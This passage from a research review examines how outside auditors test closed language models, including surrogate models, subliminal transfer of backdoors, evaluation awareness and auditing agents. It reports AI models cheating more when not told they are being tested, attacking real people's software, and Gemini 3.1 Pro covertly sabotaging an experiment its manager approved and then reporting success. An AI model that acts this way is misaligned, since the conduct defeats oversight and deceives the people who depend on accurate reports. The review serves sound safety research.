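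Few real models can produce every pattern, so the researchers extended the result to models that can fit any answers on a limited number of inputs and remain accurate on the rest. They conclude that no strategy beats random sampling in this case either. However, the proof gives only a lower limit on the remaining range, so a clever strategy might still get closer to that limit than random queries do. In experiments with linear models, simple neural networks and decision trees, more flexible models generally left a wider range. None of the experiments included language models, which are far more flexible than any of these.

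Providers can also falsify their answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up. A provider can falsify an audit of a classifier by changing very few answers. With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point between the groups.

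Their protocol makes this harder by concealing which answers matter:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of inputs.
2. The provider runs the model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a secret random sample. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the provider from seeing which ones.

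The provider now has to falsify answers throughout the large set. The auditor can catch this by including inputs whose true answers it already knows, for instance from ordinary use of the public API. The researchers calculated the chance of catching a provider who hides half of a model's gap, with 50 such inputs. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, with race as the attribute, the chance rose from 68% in a conventional audit to 90%. For gender in a set of credit-card data, it rose from 20% to 36%. For a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of the inputs, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

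An API-only auditor can't use this protocol, because the provider has to take part. The protocol also fixes the inputs in advance, so it doesn't suit a search that adapts to each reply. It might suit the confirmation step if someone extended it from yes-or-no answers to text. The auditor could mix the prompts that made the surrogate fail into a much longer list, so that a developer who wanted to hide failures wouldn't know which replies to change.

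### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently under test even if its provider does not interfere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

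This would be a serious obstacle if the model misbehaved only when it did not suspect a test. Suppose that a target fails on 1% of prompts in normal use, but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of tests. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.04%, and the auditor needs about 7,500 queries instead of 300 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, which is still feasible. But the 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, and it may not have changed its behaviour each time.

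A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the rates are right, ten runs of Fable 5.2 would have a 98% chance of including at least one case of cheating without the sentence, and a 52% chance with it.

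Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined internal readings from automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An API-only auditor couldn't make this measurement, because it depends on the model's internals. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

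Suspecting that it is being tested could also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. When they simulated the situation again, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its victims were part of the simulation. This belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

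Test awareness causes problems for an auditor both when training a surrogate and when confirming failures on the target. If the training queries look like tests, the surrogate learns how the target behaves in tests, so ordinary user prompts are safer. The auditor can then search the surrogate for failures without the target detecting a test, which is an advantage over direct testing. To confirm a failure, however, the auditor has to run the prompt on the target. If the target behaves well, the failure may have been a false alarm, or the target may have detected the test. Rewording the prompt to look like an ordinary request and trying again can help to tell these apart.

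### What prior knowledge can add

Most failures come from training data, training methods and the way language models work, rather than from someone placing them at random or protecting them with a key. Open models may share many of these causes with the target. The proof at the start of this section shows that a surrogate can't distinguish T₁ from T₂, but it doesn't make the two equally likely. If every open model the auditor has studied fails on a certain kind of prompt, the target probably does too, and the auditor can know this before querying it. Distillation on harmless replies seems to have helped Angell and colleagues in a similar way.

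Suppose again that only one prompt in 100,000 makes a target fail. The auditor has found 1,000 prompts that cause this kind of failure in an open model, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the target fails for the same reason. If it does, at least one of the prompts will make it fail. Sending all 1,000 to the target then has a 30% chance of exposing the failure, compared with 1% for 1,000 random prompts.

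A negative result is less useful. Suppose the auditor also saw a 20% chance that the target had the failure for some other reason, in which case these prompts wouldn't reveal it, and a 50% chance that it didn't have the failure at all. If none of the prompts works, the probability that the target has the failure falls from 50% to 29% (0.2 / 0.7). More prompts from the same open model would hardly reduce it further. The remaining risk comes from causes specific to the target, such as private training data, the developer's hidden instructions, or a secret objective like the one researchers trained into a model for an auditing game.

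## What distillation loses and adds

Research on subliminal learning shows that a model's ordinary replies can carry traces of its private training, so a distilled copy can pick up failures the auditor never saw. This happens mostly between models that an outside auditor can't obtain.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student trained on those numbers tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* with a cat-loving teacher and 25,800 lists of numbers, and one student chose the cat 87% of the time.

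More worrying traits can pass the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transmitted a skill, a backdoor and a tendency to cheat:

| Trait | What the student trained on | Untrained model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Replies in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 lists of numbers | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
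| Tries to cheat at chess | 100,000 lists of numbers | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The backdoor result is the most relevant to auditing, because the training data contained neither names nor French. It doesn't contradict the proof that a surrogate can't distinguish two targets whose replies are identical, because the teacher's numbers did differ from those of an unaltered model, though too subtly for a reader to notice.

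In all three cases, however, the student and the teacher were fine-tuned from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student based on a different model, Nemotron, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. It counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% before training, although it reached 80.9% when they taught it the task directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences transferred between the open models OLMo and Qwen, in both directions. The largest rise was 1.3 percentage points, and several preferences became weaker. The paper argues that the student learns a direction in its activations that has the same effect as the teacher's instruction. This would explain why the base model matters, since the same direction may have a different effect in a model with different weights.

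Feng and colleagues found weak transfer of number data across base models. They also discuss an apparent exception, in which preferences passed between different base models through answers to ordinary instructions. Later work attributed this to faint hints of the preference in the text, which people and other models could often spot. An auditor could look for such hints in the target's replies without training a surrogate.

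A closed model's developer normally keeps its base model private too, so the auditor has to start from an open model that came out of a different training run. The auditor may be able to use the same base if the product is built on an open-weight model or the developer offers a fine-tuning service. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably produced subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service. But a student made this way stays on OpenAI's servers, so the auditor still can't see its weights.

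Even a shared base might not help an auditor with an ordinary API. To transmit the backdoor, Dubiński and colleagues gave the student the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens. They also kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher, which they found by comparing the teacher's probabilities with the base model's. To train a student on text alone, they needed 4.5 million lists. That student first replied in French after about 3.4 million training examples, and its rate of French replies peaked at 17%.

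The training method also matters. Many researchers use LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA that disappeared when the addition was too small or too large. Feng and colleagues corrected this by tuning the learning rate separately for each size, and found that smaller additions consistently led to more subliminal learning. Training all the weights could also produce it, but needed orders of magnitude more data than training a very small addition.

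### Abilities that the target keeps hidden

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows why fine-tuning a distilled copy is an unreliable way to look for abilities that the target suppresses. The paper's aim was to remove dangerous abilities permanently.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean text, then used standard methods to suppress its Korean. The ability was still there, since a little more training on Korean quickly restored it. They then trained a student with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's outputs. The student learned English, but when they trained it on Korean, it improved much more slowly than its teacher had. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. The pattern was similar when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

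They also ran the reverse test, training a model that knew both languages to match one that had seen only English. The outputs became almost identical, yet this student relearned Korean quickly because it had kept a hidden ability from its own starting weights. Students that started from a mixture of a suppressed model's weights and random noise fell in between, relearning more slowly the more noise the mixture contained.

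An auditor's surrogate starts from an open model, so fine-tuning it mainly reveals capabilities the open model already had. Suppose a target learned from private data how to make a toxin, and its developer then trained it to refuse such requests. If the open model never learned this, fine-tuning the surrogate will not reveal the danger, however closely the surrogate's replies match the target's. If the open model did learn it and the target did not, fine-tuning the surrogate will reveal a danger that the target doesn't pose. The auditor can't confirm either result on the target, because that would require fine-tuning the target.

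The English and Korean models had only 100 million parameters, so the strength of the effect in large models is uncertain. However, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which gave it more information than any ordinary API returns.

### Failures that training adds

The medical surrogate in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* had the opposite problem and ended up less safe than its target. Before training, the open model it was built from gave unsafe replies to 47.66% of 5,000 adversarial prompts, close to the target's 48.88%. Training raised the rate to 65.28%. The training data were 25,000 of the target's answers to ordinary medical questions, with no examples of refusals.

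A smaller test with 50 handwritten prompts allows an estimate of precision and recall. The target gave 33 unsafe replies. If two models give unsafe replies to a and b prompts, and their verdicts differ on d prompts, then both give unsafe replies to (a + b − d) / 2 prompts. The study reports that d is 16 for the open model and the target, and 10 for the copy and the target.

| | Open model, before copying | Copy |
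|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 23 | 43 |
| Shared with the target | 20 | 33 |
| Failure precision | 87% | 77% |
| Failure recall | 61% | 100% |
| Refusals | 11 | 3 |

The copy's perfect recall doesn't strongly support premise 3, because a model that failed on all 50 prompts would also have had perfect recall, with a precision of 66%. Error consistency, which corrects for chance agreement, rises only from 0.38 to 0.48, and 50 prompts are too few to conclude much from this difference.

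Weaker safeguards explain only part of the increase. The copy failed on 21 prompts that the open model had handled safely, and the open model had refused at most 11 of these. On the remaining prompts, at least 10, the copy gave a harmful answer where the open model had given a harmless one. The copy may have become more likely to give specific medical instructions. In the larger test, the judge model classed 1,685 of the copy's unsafe replies as specialised advice, compared with 930 for the open model and 1,214 for the target.

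The verdicts on the target are doubtful. The researchers counted 43 of its 50 replies as refusals, yet the judge labelled 33 replies unsafe, so at least 26 were counted as both. If a refusal can't be a failure, the target failed at most 7 times, and the copy's precision was at most 16%.

An auditor can try to keep the student's safeguards intact, as Angell and colleagues did by adding the student's earlier refusals to the training data. But those safeguards may differ from the target's. To copy the target's safeguards, the auditor would have to send it many harmful requests and train the student on the refusals, which uses up queries and may look like an attack.

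### Parts outside the model

A commercial chatbot can include several parts besides the model. A filter may block a prompt before it reaches the model. A router may send the prompt to one of several models. The developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, may steer the reply, and a second filter may withhold it. A surrogate trained on the final replies has to imitate all of this with one set of weights.

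These parts also complicate the confirmation step. Suppose the target model shares 100 of the surrogate's failures, but a filter stops 90 of them. The auditor will confirm 10 and dismiss 90 as false alarms. The dismissals are correct for the product but not for the model, which could fail on all 100 in another product without the filter.

A student model's behaviour can depend heavily on a hidden system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 13.0%, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. Ordinary distillation may be less sensitive to the system prompt, but an auditor who doesn't know the target's prompt can't reproduce it when testing the surrogate.

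The gap is likely to be wider for agents, which use tools and work through many steps. If a surrogate had an independent 95% chance of choosing the same action as the target at each step, it would match the target through all of the first 20 steps only 36% of the time.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and its closed GPT-5.2 ran in the same software framework and faced the same attacks, so their results can be compared. In the indirect attacks, someone other than the user hid malicious instructions in the agent's tools or in material it read. A program then checked whether the harm had occurred, for instance whether money had moved.

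Attack success rates alone limit how well the surrogate can stand in for the target. If attacks work on the surrogate at rate s and on the target at rate t, recall can't exceed s / t, and precision can't exceed t / s.

| Indirect attacks | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5.2 | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workflow | 7.2% | 63.1% | 11% | 100% |
| Customer records | 9.3% | 66.4% | 14% | 100% |
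| Code | 15.7% | 79.3% | 20% | 100% |
| Web browser | 41.3% | 24.8% | 100% | 60% |
| Medical services | 62.1% | 47.2% | 100% | 76% |

In office work, an auditor who ran these attacks only on gpt-oss-120B would miss at least 88% of those that worked on GPT-5.2. The direction of the error also varies by domain, so the auditor can't correct for it with a single factor.

One reason is that gpt-oss-120B was a much weaker agent. It completed 36.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80.5% for GPT-5.2, and an agent that can't finish an ordinary task often can't finish a malicious one either. It completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks involving customer records. But it completed 56.8% of ordinary office tasks, so weakness can't fully explain the 7.2% there. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because Chen and colleagues had refined the attacks on GPT-5.1, which probably favoured attacks that work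 on GPT-5.2.

The same open model did better in *ContextualJailbreak*, where most of the conversations that jailbroke it also worked on GPT-5. That result measures precision in conversation, whereas the agent results put an upper bound on recall. A surrogate can be a good source of jailbreaks for a closed model and still miss most of that model's failures as an agent.

When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's agent framework to another, OpenClaw, the success rate of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, fell from 58.8% to 38.6%, though the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. In OpenAI's framework, agents often carried out a harmful action first and refused afterwards, possibly because the framework encouraged them to call several tools at once. A surrogate trained only on the final messages would learn to refuse but wouldn't learn to take the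 harmful actions that came before the refusals.

### Targets that change

A surrogate also goes out of date when the target changes, and the provider may not announce the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that year degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who sent 50 confirmation queries at that point would have received about eight affected replies.

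Statistical tests can often detect such changes from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in two periods, and n tokens appeared, the test computes

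S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

To test whether S is larger than expected by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the readings between the two periods and recalculated S. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year.

They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models hosted by various companies, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. Observation of the OpenAI endpoints totaled only 6.9 years, so a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year is still plausible. The method requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded in a wider survey revealed.

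The 2026 method needs only text. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, but on these prompts it sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two stops appearing. To find these prompts, Chauvin and colleagues sent random prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI confirms one of these changes in its public log, which shows that it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method fails when a model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, because the auditor can't see the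 first token.

Other tests check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) can use a few hundred queries to detect a provider that answers 10% of requests with a different model, and it met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest endpoints tested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the test and send those prompts to the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that text-based tests resist some forms of evasion but not others, and that log-probabilities give stronger guarantees.

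An auditor can check whether an API is serving the advertised open-weight model by comparing it with a reference copy. For a closed model, the auditor can only compare new replies with earlier ones. This can reveal a change since the audit began, but not whether the company was serving the advertised model on the first day. Detecting a change also doesn't show which behaviour changed, or whether the change matters for safety. The auditor has to rerun the confirmed failures on the new version, and also test a fresh sample of the surrogate's failures on it to see whether the surrogate's precision has fallen.

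## Whether a surrogate beats testing the target directly

An auditor could spend the queries and money needed for a surrogate on testing the target instead, so Premise 4 depends on how good direct testing is. Direct testing has improved quickly because language models now do much of the searching.

### Investigator models

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one model to find prompts that produce a chosen reply y from another. They first collected the target's replies to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to work backwards, from reply to prompt. Then the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired reply, and training favoured prompts x with a higher value of

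log P(y | x)

which is the log-probability that the target gives to y after reading x. Further rounds penalised strategies that the investigator had already found, so that it would discover others. With Llama-3.1 8B as the target, the investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in a standard test. It also drew out 85% of a list of common misconceptions.

An API-only auditor can't train an investigator this way on a closed model. The reward depends on the probability that the target gives a reply the auditor chose, and chat APIs rarely return that probability. Training also takes many queries. In one experiment, the first stage alone used a million of the target's replies. The auditor would have to train the investigator on an open model instead, using it as a surrogate.

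Li and colleagues tested this by sending the prompts developed on Llama-3.1 8B to other models. The success rate was 98% on the larger Llama-3.3 70B but 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 16% or 28% on GPT-4o, depending on whether the prompt was sent as a user message or a system prompt. Even these low rates on Claude and GPT-4o may partly reflect jailbreaks that people wrote, since the first stage used real chatbot conversations, which can include them. When the first stage used synthetic conversations instead, the rate was zero on Claude and at most 8% on GPT-4o.

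*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained a newer attacker model that did better. It learned to manipulate an AI agent by practising on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. On very difficult tasks it had not practised, training raised its success rate against Qwen from 1.7% to 67.0%, and it reached 56.0% against the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. This is the best case for a surrogate in direct testing, because the attacker did all its practice without querying the target.

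### Auditing agents

Other tools need only the target's replies. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. A person briefly describes a scenario, and an auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target calls, and adapts to each reply. A judge model scores the finished conversation for behaviour such as deception. According to Anthropic, the UK's AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

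A broad Petri audit is feasible for an outsider. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios, for a total of 362 conversations per target. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limits the auditor to 30 turns per conversation. With that limit, the audit would take at most 10,860 turns per target, close to the 10,000-query budget considered earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, while Grok 4 deceived users unusually often.

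In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to study more recent models. In one scenario, an agent works at an AI company, and its manager has overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, so that the experiment had no effect, and then reported success. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, and it did so in one of 20 runs.

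An auditor who had tried this scenario on the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 would have seen one case of covert sabotage in 40 runs, and might well have dropped the scenario. When tested directly, Gemini showed covert sabotage in more than half of its runs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario partly on Gemini. They also warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. A model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

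The choice of direct method matters as much as the choice of surrogate. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested command-line agents that carry out real actions, such as Claude Code, using an auditor fine-tuned for the purpose. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 82.1 for harm and risk, compared with 13.0 for Petri, and the agent never refused. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model did not close the gap. A surrogate that beats Petri at its default settings may therefore still lose to a better direct method.

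Direct testing has a weakness too, because the target may notice the test. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages, and together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised a measure of how easily the audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the target cheated. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins each audit with a real, public coding session. An auditor with a surrogate can use the same techniques in the confirmation step, so they don't favour either approach.

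### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it, which lets researchers compare what auditors can find with different kinds of access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring used to train chatbots, and to conceal that it did so. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the one with only API access did not.

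The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into features a person can interpret. A surrogate could not have supplied the training data, and a sparse autoencoder applied to its activations would reveal what the surrogate had learned, not what the target had. The API-only team lacked both resources, so the game doesn't show which was decisive, and a single team's failure is weak evidence. In a later game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) similarly found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

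In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

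| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: altering the activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

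In the second, third and fourth rows, another model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than ordinary chat. Petri's summaries distracted the agent because Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of these models had learned.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly against confession. This weakens the case for surrogates, because an auditor builds one largely to get white-box access, and here even access to the target's own activations added little.

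However, the result depends on the agent and the models. Haiku 4.5 often failed to use good evidence, and a stronger agent might gain more. White-box tools have also succeeded elsewhere. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias where tests of the replies alone showed little.

The best tools in *AuditBench* count as black-box, but an API-only auditor may not be able to use them, because many commercial chat APIs don't let customers leave the chat format or write the start of a reply. Running these tools on a surrogate is a poor alternative. For example, one hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. User sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. A surrogate trained on the target's replies to ordinary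 prompts would have had no examples of this favouritism to learn from.

### Surrogates that only choose the questions

A hybrid method uses a surrogate to decide what to ask the target, and draws its conclusions only from the target's replies. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, used one to measure whether a model ranks examples less accurately for one group of people than for another:

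gap = AUC(first group) − AUC(second group)

Here AUC is the same measure as the AUROC described earlier. Their program works in rounds:

1. It queries the target on a small sample.
2. It trains two surrogates that both roughly match the target's scores so far. One has the largest possible gap between the groups and the other the smallest.
3. It queries the target on the inputs where the two surrogates disagree most, then retrains them.

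As replies accumulate, the two gaps move closer together, and the estimate is the midpoint between them. The table shows how many queries this method needed to bring the average error below a given limit, compared with random sampling balanced across groups.

| Target | Error limit | With surrogates | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
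| | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the surrogates reduced the number of queries about fivefold at the stricter limit but by less than a third at the looser one. The stricter limit is the relevant one because the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, and an error of 0.05 would exceed it. The 95% interval for balanced sampling is wide, from 564 to 3,060 queries, so the reduction could be much smaller or larger than fivefold.

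The surrogates were small BERT models, an older type of language model, and did not need to be good copies of the target. Hartmann and colleagues found that a surrogate needed about 500 to 750 queries to imitate the target reliably, more than the whole audit of GPT-4.1-mini used. It needed far fewer to rank inputs by how informative they would be.

This is an advantage over direct sampling on a closed model, but the task was to estimate an average, and every score from the target helps with that. In red teaming, when failures are rare, nearly every reply is harmless and gives the surrogates almost nothing to learn from. The program also started with about 50,000 biographies whose correct answers the auditor already knew.

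### Scoring an agent's actions

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, used a surrogate to decide which of an agent's actions to check. When an agent makes a wrong call to a tool, for instance to issue a refund, there may be no error message. The researchers, at Amazon, wanted a warning sign for agents whose APIs reveal no log-probabilities. They gave a small open model, usually Qwen3-32B, the same context and tool descriptions as the agent, along with the call that the agent proposed. The open model did not have to act like the agent. Its log-probabilities supplied four signals:

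- Verdict: the probability of "yes" when asked whether the call is correct, as a share of the total for "yes" and "no".
- Likelihood: the log-probability of the values in the call, such as an amount or a date.
- Contrast: log P(call | full context) − log P(call | context without the user's request). This discounts values that are likely whatever the user asked for.
- Tool choice: whether the open model prefers the agent's choice of tool to similar tools.

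The table shows how well the signals separated correct actions from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The last column gives the AUROC of the agent's own stated confidence for comparison.

| Task | Verdict | Best other signal | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step coding (AppWorld) | 0.894 | – | 0.788 |
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 0.825 | – | 0.598 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 0.733 | – | 0.715 |
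| Nested tool calls (NESTFUL) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Risk of choosing the wrong tool | 0.592 | 0.681 | 0.624 |
| Required value withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

The programming and database results come from a larger open model. Across five datasets, the smaller model's verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022 on average, so the large gain on hard programming problems is not typical.

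Sampling the agent repeatedly was a poor substitute for the surrogate on two closed models. They repeated the identical call 94–96% of the time, so disagreement between attempts was a weak signal (AUROC 0.57–0.62, versus 0.72–0.77 for the surrogate). On two models from an open-weight family that varied their answers more, repeated sampling was competitive with the surrogate, but it required five extra runs of the agent for each call.

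The signals helped direct a limited amount of checking. The researchers planted one wrong call in each task and allowed a review of one call per task. Reviewing the call with the lowest score led to a repair 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a call chosen at random.

The method missed errors in which the agent left out a necessary action, because there was no call to score. The likelihood signal was also sometimes reversed, because the open model gave a wrong but common value a higher likelihood than a correct but unusual one. An auditor needs labelled examples of each kind of task to detect this reversal.

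In a live test, showing agents the score after each step raised their success rate from 59.5% to 73.1% on AppWorld and from 39.9% to 51.8% on a set of command-line tasks. Replacing the scores with random numbers raised the AppWorld rate almost as much, to 72.7%, so without this comparison it would have been easy to overrate the signal. Failed steps on AppWorld mostly produced error messages anyway, so the scores added little information. On the command-line tasks, random numbers raised the rate to only 44.0%.

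The method saves a red teamer reviewing time but no queries, because the target has to act before the surrogate can score the action. It also detects mistakes rather than harm, so an agent that correctly carries out a dangerous request could get a high score.

### When a surrogate pays

The choice between a surrogate and direct testing depends on two hit rates. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) defines α as the chance that a prompt drawn from a surrogate gets the desired result from the target. If the auditor sends only prompts that have already made the surrogate fail, α is the surrogate's failure precision.

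Let β be the hit rate of the best direct method, B the query budget, and C the number of queries needed to build the surrogate. The auditor can expect about α(B − C) failures with the surrogate and βB without it, so the surrogate is better if

α / β > B / (B − C)

This counts repeated failures as new ones and assumes that the auditor finds none while building the surrogate. A borrowed open model has C = 0, so it only needs a higher hit rate than direct testing. With a budget of 10,000 queries, a surrogate that takes 5,000 to build needs twice the hit rate of direct testing, and one that takes 9,000 needs ten times. The auditor can spread those 9,000 queries over several audits, but only while the target stays the same. Over six audits with the same budget each, building the surrogate takes 1,500 queries per audit, and it needs only about 1.2 times the hit rate.

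The formula also leaves out the cost of computing. At an assumed $3 an hour for a processor and two cents a query, 50 hours of training and searching cost as much as 7,500 queries. A surrogate is therefore most attractive when the provider limits queries or responds slowly, and least attractive when a tight budget is the only limit on queries.

Even free computing helps only if the auditor has a search method that depends on gradients, activations or long training, and whose results transfer to the target. GCG uses gradients, but its attacks mostly failed to transfer to recent closed models. An attacker trained against an open model, as in *David vs. Goliath*, is more promising.

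The failures also need to be common enough to leave traces in the replies used to train a distilled surrogate or, if the surrogate is a borrowed model, to have the same cause in it as in the target. If a direct method already succeeds on nearly every attempt, no surrogate can have a much higher hit rate.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare surrogates with direct red teaming at an equal budget on a current frontier model. Hartmann and colleagues come closest, but they measured average bias in a small commercial model. Wu and colleagues compared searching on a surrogate with searching on the target itself, but they used open targets whose weights the search could read, which an API-only auditor can't do.

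*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a template for such an experiment. It gives a red teamer a fixed amount of computing and a choice between many prompts from a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and fewer from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The red teamer uses a small sample from each to forecast which will find the worst failure. An experiment on surrogates could likewise fix the total cost and compare four ways of spending it:

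- a strong auditing agent that tests the target directly;
- a search on a borrowed open model, with all target queries going to confirmation;
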